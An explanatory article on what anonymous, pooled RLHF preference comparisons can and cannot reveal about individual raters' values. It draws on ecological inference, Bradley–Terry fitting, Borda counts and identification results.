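# What pooled human preference data can and cannot reveal about individual raters' values

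## How preferences are pooled, and why this is an ecological inference problem

Preference data are records of people's choices between responses from an AI system. A rater reads a prompt and two responses to it, then picks the better one. Each such choice is called a comparison. Developers of large language models use comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. AI systems now do part of the judging. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), in its 2026 revision, puts the cost of an AI judgement at less than one cent and the cost of a human judgement at a dollar or more. Companies still use human comparisons, however, and many regard theirs as a competitive advantage.

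*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach, which pools comparisons from many raters to train one model. But raters disagree, and someone may later want to know what a particular rater values, or whether raters in India and France want different things. If nobody recorded who chose what, that question has the same form as one political scientists have worked on for decades: how did Black and white voters vote, given only the totals for each precinct and a census? They call this ecological inference, which means estimating how individuals or groups behave from totals that mix them.

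### From the rater's screen to the reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) that shares the textbook's title, works through a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements of many language models. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and suggesting a check of a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

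Liu and colleagues write the resulting record as a triple of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the less preferred response $y_l$. A training set is a list of $n$ such triples, indexed by $i$ from 1 to $n$, with no subscript for the person who made each comparison.

Each comparison in the pooled data is therefore anonymous, with nothing to link it to the rater's other choices or to their country, age or religion. This hardly matters for the South African question, because one of the answers is out of date. It matters more for an example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), in which a user is struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, so two careful raters with different preferences would give the same pair of responses opposite labels.

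Developers usually discard the strength of a preference too. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) reports that Meta's raters for Llama 2, a language model from 2023, chose between two responses and then marked how much better their choice was, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Developers can use these ratings in training, but according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), they more often reduce each pair to a chosen and a rejected response and leave the size of the gap out of the objective. The record is then the same whether a rater could barely decide or found the rejected response appalling.

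The Llama 2 rating interface required raters to pick one of two responses even when they could not decide. Other studies let raters decline to choose but discard that information when they pool the answers. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked ten raters per scenario which of two actions was preferable and let them answer "neutral", which they did in 7% of about 23,000 annotations. To compute the human preference rate, the researchers counted each neutral answer as half a vote for each action, so ten neutral raters produce the same rate as five who firmly prefer one action and five who firmly prefer the other. Readers can still distinguish these cases because the researchers released the annotations, but they could not do so with a dataset that records only chosen and rejected responses.

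The same person may answer similar prompts differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for such inconsistencies in PRISM and in PluriHarms, another dataset of preference scores, and found that they were routine for the typical rater, not limited to a few careless ones. The finding depends on knowing which answers came from the same person, because in anonymous data one rater who gives conflicting answers looks the same as two raters with opposite views.

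When several raters judge the same pair of responses, a dataset may keep only a consensus label. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on aggregated preferences cannot distinguish cases where all raters agree from cases where they split evenly. This is nearly right for majority labels, since votes of ten to nil and six to four produce the same label. It is too strong for data that keep every comparison, because the pooled share, meaning the fraction of all comparisons of a pair that favour a given response, differs between unanimity and an even split. But the pooled share cannot show which raters preferred which response.

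The surviving triples go into the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r(x,A)$ is the score of response A to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a chance of one half; a lead of two points gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities as they were, so comparisons can fix only the differences between scores. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ of the reward model that minimise the average, over all comparisons, of the loss

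$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the model scores one response two points above the other. The loss is 0.13 if the rater chose that response and 2.13 if the rater chose the other, in which case the next training step narrows the gap between the scores.

The pooled loss uses a single function $r$ for all raters. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead model each person $n$ as having their own utility function $u_n$ and choosing A over B with probability $\sigma(u_n(A) - u_n(B))$.

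### Robinson's correlations

Sociologists had the same problem when they studied the people living in an area. They often had percentages for counties or states but no data on individuals, so they correlated the percentages and drew conclusions about individuals. In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson tested this method in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, using the 1930 United States census, which allowed him to calculate correlations for both areas and individuals.

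| Correlation with illiteracy, population aged ten and over | Individuals | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

By Robinson's counts about 16% of Black Americans were illiterate, against just under 3% of white Americans. Between individuals that makes a modest correlation. Between states it is almost four times as large, and it grows again when the states merge into bigger areas. For immigrants even the sign is wrong. About 10% of the foreign-born were illiterate and about 3% of the native-born, yet the states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants had tended to settle where the native-born read well. (In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level figures. Their corrected value for foreign birth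 is −0.46, still negative.)

The reason is that the individual correlation depends on the cells in each area's table of race by literacy, while the correlation between areas depends only on the tables' row and column totals. Many different sets of cells fit the same totals. Of New England's 6.7 million residents aged ten and over, 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. The census counted 4,000 people who were both, but the totals alone would have allowed any number from zero to 76,000.

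Robinson concluded that correlations between areas are not valid substitutes for correlations between individuals, and he hoped to stop people from computing correlations between areas for that purpose. That advice is hard to follow when only area-level data exist. King, Rosen and Tanner (2004), in *Information in Ecological Inference*, give the example of historians who want to know who voted for the Nazi party in Weimar Germany but cannot survey those voters seventy years later.

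### One equation, two unknowns

For a single precinct, King and colleagues set out the problem as an identity, which in slightly lighter notation reads

$$T = X\,b + (1-X)\,w.$$

In the running example, $T$ is the fraction of voting-age people in the precinct who voted, and $X$ is the fraction who are Black. The quantities of interest are $b$, the fraction of Black people who voted, and $w$, the fraction of white people who voted. Election results supply $T$ and the census supplies $X$, but nobody can link the two sources person by person, so $b$ and $w$ are not observed. The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly regardless of why people voted or stayed home.

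In preference data, the precinct corresponds to a batch, which is a part of the data with its own mix of raters, such as the data from one vendor or one country.

| Symbol | In a precinct | In a batch of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | Fraction of people who voted | Pooled share: fraction of comparisons that favour response A |
| $X$ | Fraction of people who are Black | Group share: fraction of comparisons that come from the group |
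| $b$ | Fraction of Black people who voted | Fraction of the group's choices that favour A |
| $w$ | Fraction of white people who voted | Fraction of everyone else's choices that favour A |

If the batch covers many pairs, "A" has to stand for the same kind of response in each pair, such as the more cautious one. Otherwise, the shares have no common meaning.

In a constructed example, religious raters supply 40% of the comparisons in a batch, and 58% of all choices favour the reply that affirms the user's faith. If $b$ is the share of religious raters' choices that favour that reply and $w$ is the share among secular raters, then $0.58 = 0.4\,b + 0.6\,w$. One solution is $b = 0.70$ and $w = 0.50$, where religious raters lean towards the reply and secular raters split evenly. Another is $b = w = 0.58$, where the groups do not differ. A third is $b = 0.25$ and $w = 0.80$, where religious raters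 mostly reject the reply and secular raters mostly choose it. All three fit the batch equally well. Most people would dismiss the third, probably rightly, but they would be relying on what they know about religious people rather than on the batch.

More comparisons from the same mix of raters would estimate $T$ more precisely but would not help separate $b$ from $w$. A second batch, say from another country, adds a second equation but also a second pair of unknowns, because a group's average can differ between countries. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, compare this with the basic problem in causal inference, where a patient either takes the drug or does not, and the other outcome is never observed. Both problems have two unknowns for every data point, and with $K$ groups instead of two, an area has $K$ unknowns. The identity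 still rules out most combinations of $b$ and $w$, and both the method of bounds and ecological regression start from it.

### Where the analogy with voting fails

Election analysts can look $X$ up, though the figure is sometimes rough. For the 1968 presidential election, Kuriwaki and McCartan use 1970 census figures that cover everyone of voting age, including people who did not vote. For preference data, $X$ is often unavailable too, which leaves one equation with three unknowns. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, examined Google's 2023 and 2024 reports on Gemini. In them, Google said it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data collection,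 without making clear whether that includes preference data. The survey also found no figure for how many comparisons Google had collected.

A headcount of raters would not give $X$ either, because raters, unlike voters, do not all count equally. Suppose a pool has 100 raters, ten of whom belong to the group, and each of those ten judges five times as many pairs as each of the other raters. The group then makes up 10% of the raters but supplies 36% of the comparisons, and the value of $X$ in the identity is 36%.

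A vote is also a deliberate act, whereas a label may come from a rater who misread the instructions, clicked the wrong button or stopped paying attention. Xu and colleagues report an analysis of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases looked like pure error. This suggests that most disagreement between raters is not just error. It does not show that each rater would give the same answer on another day, and the inconsistencies in PRISM are a reason to doubt it. The accounting identity still holds, since it is true of any labels, noisy or not. But $b$ is then the average of a group's labels, and inferring the group's values from it requires a further argument.

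Preference data have one advantage over election data: researchers can assign items to raters at random. Voters choose where to live, and their reasons can be related to how they vote. Kuriwaki and McCartan illustrate the problem with the 1968 vote for George Wallace, the segregationist candidate. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in the counties with the largest Black populations. Almost no Black voters supported him (0.3% in a survey of the former Confederate states), but white voters in those counties supported him more than white voters elsewhere did. Someone who looked only at the county totals could wrongly conclude that Black voters favored Wallace. Random assignment prevents this kind of sorting. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang and colleagues showed each participant 20 prompts drawn at random from 60, so a person's views could not influence which prompts that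 person judged.

Random assignment works only within a pool of raters. Nobody assigns people at random to Brazil or France, or to one data vendor rather than another, so a comparison between such batches is open to the same objection as a comparison between counties. Random assignment also makes it harder to learn about groups from differences in the mix of raters, because if every item goes to a random sample from the same pool, the group shares barely vary from item to item.

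### Three targets

"What raters value" can mean what one rater would choose, if asked, across many prompts. It can also mean a group's average, which $b$ and $w$ measure. Kuriwaki and McCartan distinguish a group's average within one area from its average over all areas, which weights each area by the number of group members there. Finally, the phrase can mean the distribution of values in the population, which describes how many raters lean each way and how strongly.

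A group's average preference does not show how preferences vary among its members or what any one member prefers. In a constructed group with an average of $b = 0.7$, every member might favour A 70% of the time, or 70% of members might always favour A and the rest never. Even if we knew the group was divided in this second way, we could not tell which side a given rater was on.

Zhang and colleagues could chart a distribution of values because they kept each participant's answers together. They scored each chosen response 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other contrasting economic and physical security with self-expression, then averaged each person's scores on each scale. In each country most people sat near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each corner, a spread that a national average would have hidden.

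Some public datasets make this kind of work possible. PRISM and Community Alignment both link each rater's judgements to one another. Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment with 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. More than 2,500 of its sets of responses have at least ten raters each, so researchers can see where the same people agree and disagree over the same material. HelpSteer2 is an intermediate case. According to Xu and colleagues, it first appeared with only the mean score of five raters for each response, and its publishers added the individual annotations later. Individual annotations show how raters split on one item, but finding out whether the same people take the same side every time also requires an identifier for each rater that stays the same across items.

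The best-known early datasets offer less. Xu and colleagues cite two from 2022, OpenAI's for InstructGPT and Anthropic's, as examples of data with a single rater per item or one consensus label. The practice also occurs outside preference data. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of datasets for detecting hate speech, found that 78 of them, more than half, include no information about who the raters were. The makers of 48 datasets set labels by simple majority vote, and the makers of nine discarded the items on which their raters disagreed.

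## What a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons estimates

Training a Bradley–Terry model produces scores even if no single score function underlies the raters' choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what those scores are without assuming that the model is true. The data contain one probability for each pair of responses, and training finds the scores that most closely match those probabilities. When raters disagree, these scores can differ from the raters' average preference, even about which of two responses is better.

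### The closest match to the pooled shares

Let $P(x,A,B)$ be the chance that a random comparison from the data has the prompt $x$, with A as the preferred response and B as the rejected one. Among comparisons of these two responses, A then wins with probability

$$\omega(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{P(x,A,B)}{P(x,A,B) + P(x,B,A)}.$$

Pukdee and colleagues call the full set of these probabilities the conditional preference distribution. With unlimited data, $\omega$ is the pooled share for the pair. Anonymous comparisons contain only these shares and how often people compared each pair.

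The average training loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = C + Z\;\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(A \succ B \mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_\theta(x,A) - r_\theta(x,B))\big)\Big].$$

$C$ and $Z$ are constants, and $C$ reflects the randomness of the choices, which no set of scores can remove. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probability is from the pooled share, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. Training therefore finds the probabilities closest to the pooled shares among those a Bradley–Terry model can produce, which is called a projection.

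With only two responses, the model can always match the pooled share exactly, because any share $\omega$ strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to a score difference equal to its log odds, $\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$. With three responses, the scores constrain one another. If 73% of choices favour A over B and 73% favour B over C, each gap is one point, so the gap between A and C must be two points, and the model predicts that 88% of choices favour A over C. If the real figure differs, no scores fit all three pairs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for an exact fit: the log odds must sum to zero around every closed loop of pairs, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A.

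Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a Bradley–Terry model can match the pooled shares exactly. For each prompt, a developer draws the preferred response from one source and the rejected response from another, independently. Any pooled shares that the model can match exactly could also have arisen in this way. Independence fails badly when someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

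Disagreement between raters can also cause a poor match. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a pool of raters may fit no Bradley–Terry model even if every rater follows one. More data do not remove the mismatch, as Pukdee and colleagues confirmed in a simulation with 16 responses. When the data followed a Bradley–Terry model, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. They then altered the probabilities so that no Bradley–Terry model could match them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. The fitted scores again approached the best fit, but the error in the probabilities fell only from 10.2 points to 6.6.

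A reward model's good fit to pooled comparisons is not evidence that raters share values. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent a habitual liking for familiar formats or concise answers, which may have little to do with what raters would choose on reflection.

### One pair, two groups

Even an exact match may not give the average preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else, but the information matters a great deal to the low-income minority.

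In a hypothetical example, response A leaves out the grant and response B includes it. A is better by 1 for 70% of raters and worse by 4 for the other 30%. Each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model and supplies the same number of comparisons.

| | 70% of raters | 30% of raters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of A minus utility of B | +1 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Chance of choosing A | 0.731 | 0.018 | 0.517 |
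| Distance of that chance from one half | +0.231 | −0.482 | +0.017 |

The pooled share is $0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 = 0.517$. Its log odds are about 0.07, so the reward model scores A above B by 0.07, even though A is worse by 0.5 on average.

The sign is wrong because the logistic curve levels off as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference is four times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the chance of choosing A only about twice as far from one half. If the minority's difference were −40 instead of −4, the average would drop to −11.3, yet the fitted difference would still be about +0.05, because a rater who already chooses B 98% of the time can barely choose it more often.

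Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show how this works over many pairs. They assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of the raters' own weights in which each rater counts according to

$$w = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(d)\,(1-\sigma(d))\big],$$

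where $d$ is the utility difference that the rater sees in a pair. This is the average variance of the rater's choices. It is largest for someone who could go either way, and it approaches zero for someone who always knows which response they want. The fit therefore gives the most influence to the least decided raters.

The other effect is shrinkage. When groups have opposite preferences, their choices partly cancel and the pooled share moves towards one half. In the example, every rater sees a difference of at least 1, but the fitted difference is only 0.07. Shrinkage can occur without a change of sign. If 60% of raters prefer A by 3 and 40% prefer B by 3, the average difference is 0.6 and the fitted difference is 0.37. If raters' differences are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 3, the fitted difference is 0.46. A small gap between two scores can reflect either indifference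 or strong disagreement.

These calculations use the Bradley–Terry model, which measures the strength of a preference by how consistently a rater chooses the better response. A utility difference of 4 means choosing it 98% of the time. A careful rater with a mild preference might be just as consistent as one for whom the choice decides whether they can afford college, and averaging their utilities would then count the two preferences as equally strong.

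### The score as a Borda count

When a prompt has more than two responses, the score of each one also depends on the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. In their version, the Borda count of a response is its average pooled share against all $m$ responses in the set, with one half for the tie against itself:

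$$\mathrm{BC}(A) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{B} p(A,B).$$

$p(A,B)$ is the share of pooled comparisons between A and B that favor A. The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparison for every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score. A small penalty on large scores guarantees that a best fit exists. Under these conditions, A scores higher than B exactly when A has the higher Borda count. The theorem covers only the order of the scores, not the distances between them.

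The reason is easiest to see without the penalty. At the best fit, a tiny change in A's score leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

$$\sum_{B \neq A} \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \sum_{B \neq A} p(A,B).$$

The left side is the sum of the win rates the model predicts for A, and the right side is the sum of A's win rates in the data. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted sum, so it must also have a higher actual sum.

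Siththaranjan and colleagues rewrite the Borda count in a form that shows what each rater contributes. If raters always choose the response they like better, each rater contributes the response's percentile in their own ranking, and their utilities affect the count only through that ranking. A response ranked last counts the same whether one rater finds it slightly worse than the rest or another finds it appalling.

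The fitted order can differ from the order of average utility even when, unlike in the Pell Grant case, the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. Response A has a utility of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest, B has 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and C has 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats both B and C with 60% of the choices, and B beats C with 90%, so the majorities also rank A first, B second and C third. But the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, which puts B first because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

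Siththaranjan and colleagues identify one condition under which the two orders agree. Roughly, raters' deviations from the average must be independent from one response to another and follow the same distribution for every response. This is plausible for random slips of attention, but much less so for religion or politics, where only some responses divide people.

Whether average utility is the better target is debatable. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, and that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues defend the average on technical grounds. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of each rater's utilities, so they look for a way of combining utilities that ranks the responses the same way wherever the zero points lie. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum does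 this, and unequal weights would need a special justification. A developer might have one, such as concern for disadvantaged users.

A Borda count has a further drawback as a measure of values: it depends on which responses people happened to compare. Shirali and colleagues extend the theorem to pairs that do not all appear equally often. They work with direct preference optimization, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and note that similar conclusions hold for reward models. In one of their examples, two equally large groups disagree about two responses, and a third response makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison. Raising that figure to 4% reverses the order of the first two, though no rater has changed their mind and the data are unlimited. (Unequal mixes of raters across pairs can cause reversals of their own.)

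Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to examine how common such reversals might be. They estimated how much different groups of respondents liked each answer option and calculated Borda counts from those estimates. In 306 questions, or 20%, some change in how often the options appeared would alter the ranking, and in 136 it would alter the top choice. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When the options were sampled equally, the Borda count put the third of the four options first, although none of the three political groups liked it best. The average put "not at all likely" first. These figures depend on the researchers' model of choice, because Pew's respondents picked one option from a list rather than comparing pairs.

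### Lukewarm coffee

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation of two raters who judge coffee by its temperature, one preferring it iced and the other hot. Each comparison uses a randomly chosen rater and two random coffee temperatures, and the simulation records the rater's choice but not their identity.

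The simulation's scale runs from −10 to 10. The first rater's preferences form a narrow peak at −2.5, and the second rater's form a wider peak at 2.5. The first rater makes 40% of the comparisons and the second makes 60%. Each rater's choices, taken separately, follow the Bradley–Terry model. Dumoulin and colleagues then trained a model to produce coffee temperatures, assuming that a single rater had made all the choices. The model produced lukewarm temperatures, which neither rater enjoys.

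The rater who likes iced coffee chooses lukewarm over hot, and the rater who likes hot coffee chooses lukewarm over iced, so both raters sometimes choose intermediate temperatures. When iced is compared with hot, their strong preferences cancel out and each option gets about half of the pooled choices. The choice therefore looks almost unimportant in the data.

A companion simulation used one rater who likes both iced and hot coffee, with the same two peaks in the same proportions. Training on that rater's choices recovered both peaks, so the failure comes from dividing the two tastes between two people and then treating them as one rater.

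Dumoulin and colleagues found the same pattern with text. They trained one language model on short sentences and another on long ones, and used them as simulated raters. A third model, trained on a mixture of their choices, produced medium-length sentences much more often than either of them would. When a single simulated rater liked both short and long sentences, the trained model learned to write both. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing which of them made each choice, by fitting a model with two raters, but the same approach failed on the sentences. What the standard fit returns doesn't settle whether anonymous choices can reveal a distribution of values, which is a question about identification.

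The simulated raters have much neater tastes than people do. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The criterion stands in for the rater's identity. The prompts in the two parts differ so much that a model could infer the criterion from them, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They trained three reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

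| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt | Picks the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without a record of the criterion | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model scores between the other two on both tests. Someone who saw only its scores might conclude that the raters care moderately about harm, even though raters put harmlessness first in half of the labels and judged something else in the other half.

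### Why a better method cannot recover the average

The constructed Pell Grant example shows that, for a single pair, no other way of fitting the same data can reliably recover the average. Compare its population with one in which everybody prefers A by 0.07. In both, 51.7% of choices favour A, so the anonymous data are the same. The average difference is −0.5 in the first population and +0.07 in the second. Any method must return the same answer for both, so it gets the sign wrong for one of them.

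Siththaranjan and colleagues published an argument of this kind for raters who always choose the response they prefer. Shirali and colleagues extend it to any model in which the chance of a choice varies continuously with the difference in utility, including Bradley–Terry. They also require less of the method, which need only order the responses correctly slightly more often than a random guess would, given a limited number of comparisons.

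One of their proofs takes any population, adds raters who are indifferent between all the responses, and multiplies the original raters' utilities so that the overall average stays the same. In the constructed example, if 99% of raters are indifferent, 0.7% prefer A by 100 and 0.3% prefer B by 400, the average difference is still −0.5, but the pooled share is 0.502. With more indifferent raters and still larger utilities for the rest, the data become impossible to tell from coin flips. This happens whatever the order of the responses by average utility, so no method can recover that order from the data for every population.

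That proof assumes utilities have no upper limit, which may not be true of real people. The comparison of the two populations above doesn't need this assumption, since nobody in either has a utility difference larger than 4. Pooled data doesn't link the choices made by the same person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that enough repeated comparisons by the same people can recover the order of average utility.

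A model trained on pooled comparisons can still be reasonably good for the average person, even though its scores do not measure what the average person wants. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss as the ratio of the best average utility a model could achieve to the average utility the trained model delivers. If raters choose with some randomness, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the guarantees on this ratio are much less pessimistic than in classical voting theory, where voters always pick their favourite.

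### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues accept that the average utility cannot be recovered in general, and propose an extra assumption, symmetry, that would make it recoverable. Under symmetry, raters' deviations from the average utility have the same distribution when their signs are reversed. For example, a preference for A over B that is 2 units stronger than average is as common as one that is 2 units weaker.

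If raters' deviations from the average are symmetric, the majority on each pair is on the same side as the average. When the average difference is zero, the deviations cancel and the pooled share is exactly one half. A positive average difference raises the share above one half, and a negative one lowers it below. The size of the share is still distorted.

The usual loss tries to match the sizes as well. Responses that divide raters more have their gaps shrunk more, and a single set of scores must then compromise between distortions of different sizes. As a result, standard training can return the wrong order even when symmetry holds. The sign estimator ignores the sizes. It looks for the scores whose order agrees with as many individual choices as possible:

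$$\hat u = \arg\min_{u}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\operatorname{sign}(u(A) - u(B))\big],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 otherwise. With unlimited data, and a class of score functions that includes the average utility, this recovers the order of average utilities. If utilities are weighted sums of features and the compared responses vary enough, it also recovers the relative weights of those features in the average. It does not recover how large the utilities are or how they vary between raters. An exact search for the best scores is too slow in general, so in practice the researchers replace the sign function with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training.

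The sign estimator would return the right order in the example with utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2, because the majorities there agree with the average on every pair. It would fail in the Pell Grant example, where the deviations are far from symmetric, at +1.5 for 70% of raters and −3.5 for the other 30%. The majority prefers A, so the sign estimator would also put A first. It corrects for the way standard training combines many pairs, but it gives a minority with a great deal at stake no more protection than a majority vote does. Anonymous data could refute symmetry, though not confirm it, by showing majorities that run in a circle from A to B to C and back to A, which symmetry rules out.

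Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. Each was a "digital twin", a persona built from a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a summary of those answers, estimated the probability that the persona would prefer one response to the other in each of 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a utility function to each persona and treated the average of the 200 functions as the truth. Standard training disagreed with that average on roughly 13% of the pairs, and the sign estimator on just under 8% (the abstract gives 12% and 8%). The sign estimator also did better than a method that used the personas' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups.

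The researchers did not build symmetry into the personas, so the result suggests that the method can work despite some departure from it. The departure may have been mild, since two random personas differed on average by only 10 percentage points in their chance of preferring a given response. When Aouad and colleagues exaggerated the differences between personas, the sign estimator's advantage grew. But they multiplied every deviation from the average by the same factor, which makes disagreements larger but not more lopsided.

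## What anonymous two-way choices leave undetermined, and which extra answers settle it

In a constructed population, half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. The two populations have no ranking in common, but in each, half of the raters prefer A to B, half prefer A to C and half prefer B to C. If raters compare two responses at a time and nobody records who chose what, the two populations produce the same data, however many raters take part.

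The difference matters to anyone who has to pick a response. B would make a good compromise in the first population, where it is everyone's second choice, but in the second it is the favourite of half the raters and the last choice of the rest.

A quantity is identified if the distribution of the observable data fixes it uniquely, so that enough data would reveal it. Pooled shares do not identify what fraction of raters holds each ranking. Three responses have six possible rankings, so describing the population takes five numbers (the sixth follows because the fractions add up to one), but the data supply only three shares, one for each pair. Doignon and Rexhep (2015) note in *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* that, for $n$ responses, the set of shares that mixtures of rankings can produce has dimension $n(n-1)/2$. Ten responses therefore give 45 shares but have more than 3.6 million possible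 rankings.

The pooled shares do rule out some populations. Suppose every rater has a fixed ranking, 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. At most 20% of raters depart from each preference, so at least 60% rank A, B, C in that order and therefore prefer A to C. If fewer than 60% prefer A to C, some raters have no fixed ranking. A complete test would check every inequality of this kind, which is impractical for more than a few responses. According to Doignon and Rexhep, the shortest full list of these inequalities has 910 entries for six responses, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight.

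### Three readings of an even split

Real raters also waver, and sometimes have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out which of these possibilities anonymous comparisons cannot rule out. It considers one pair of responses at a time, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model or any other formula for how people choose.

Count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1, and no strict preference as 0. The zero covers ties, refusals and responses that the rater cannot compare. Let $m$ be the average a rater would reach by judging the pair many times, and let $a$ be the fraction of those occasions on which the rater would have no strict preference. Three quantities then describe the population:

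| Quantity | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | Mean of $m$ over raters | Average direction: which response raters favour overall, and how clearly |
| $\tau$ | Variance of $m$ between raters | Persistent disagreement: how far raters' stable leanings differ |
| $\alpha$ | Mean of $a$ over raters | Share of judgements without a strict preference |

The interface forces a choice, and Saravanan and colleagues assume that raters without a preference pick either response with equal chance. The pooled share of A is then $(1+\mu)/2$, so anonymous comparisons identify $\mu$. For the other two quantities, which cannot be negative, they give only upper limits:

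$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

Both limits follow from one fact about each rater. Someone who has no preference a fraction $a$ of the time cannot average more than $1-a$ in either direction, so $|m| \le 1-a$. Averaging this over raters gives the first limit. The second follows because $m^2$ is never larger than $|m|$, so the average of $m^2$, which equals $\tau + \mu^2$, cannot exceed $1-\alpha$. The harder half of the theorem is that for every combination of $\tau$ and $\alpha$ within these limits, some population produces exactly the observed pooled share, so none of them can be excluded.

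For a 50/50 split, $\mu$ is zero and the limits reduce to $\tau + \alpha \le 1$. A developer would need to respond quite differently to each of the extreme cases.

| Population behind a 50/50 split | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Sensible reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater has a preference each time, but it changes at random | 0 | 0 | Average out the noise |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | Give different users different responses |
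| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | Ask for more information, or let the model abstain |

Anonymous comparisons offer no basis for choosing between these reactions. Any test to tell two such populations apart is wrong at least half the time for one of them.

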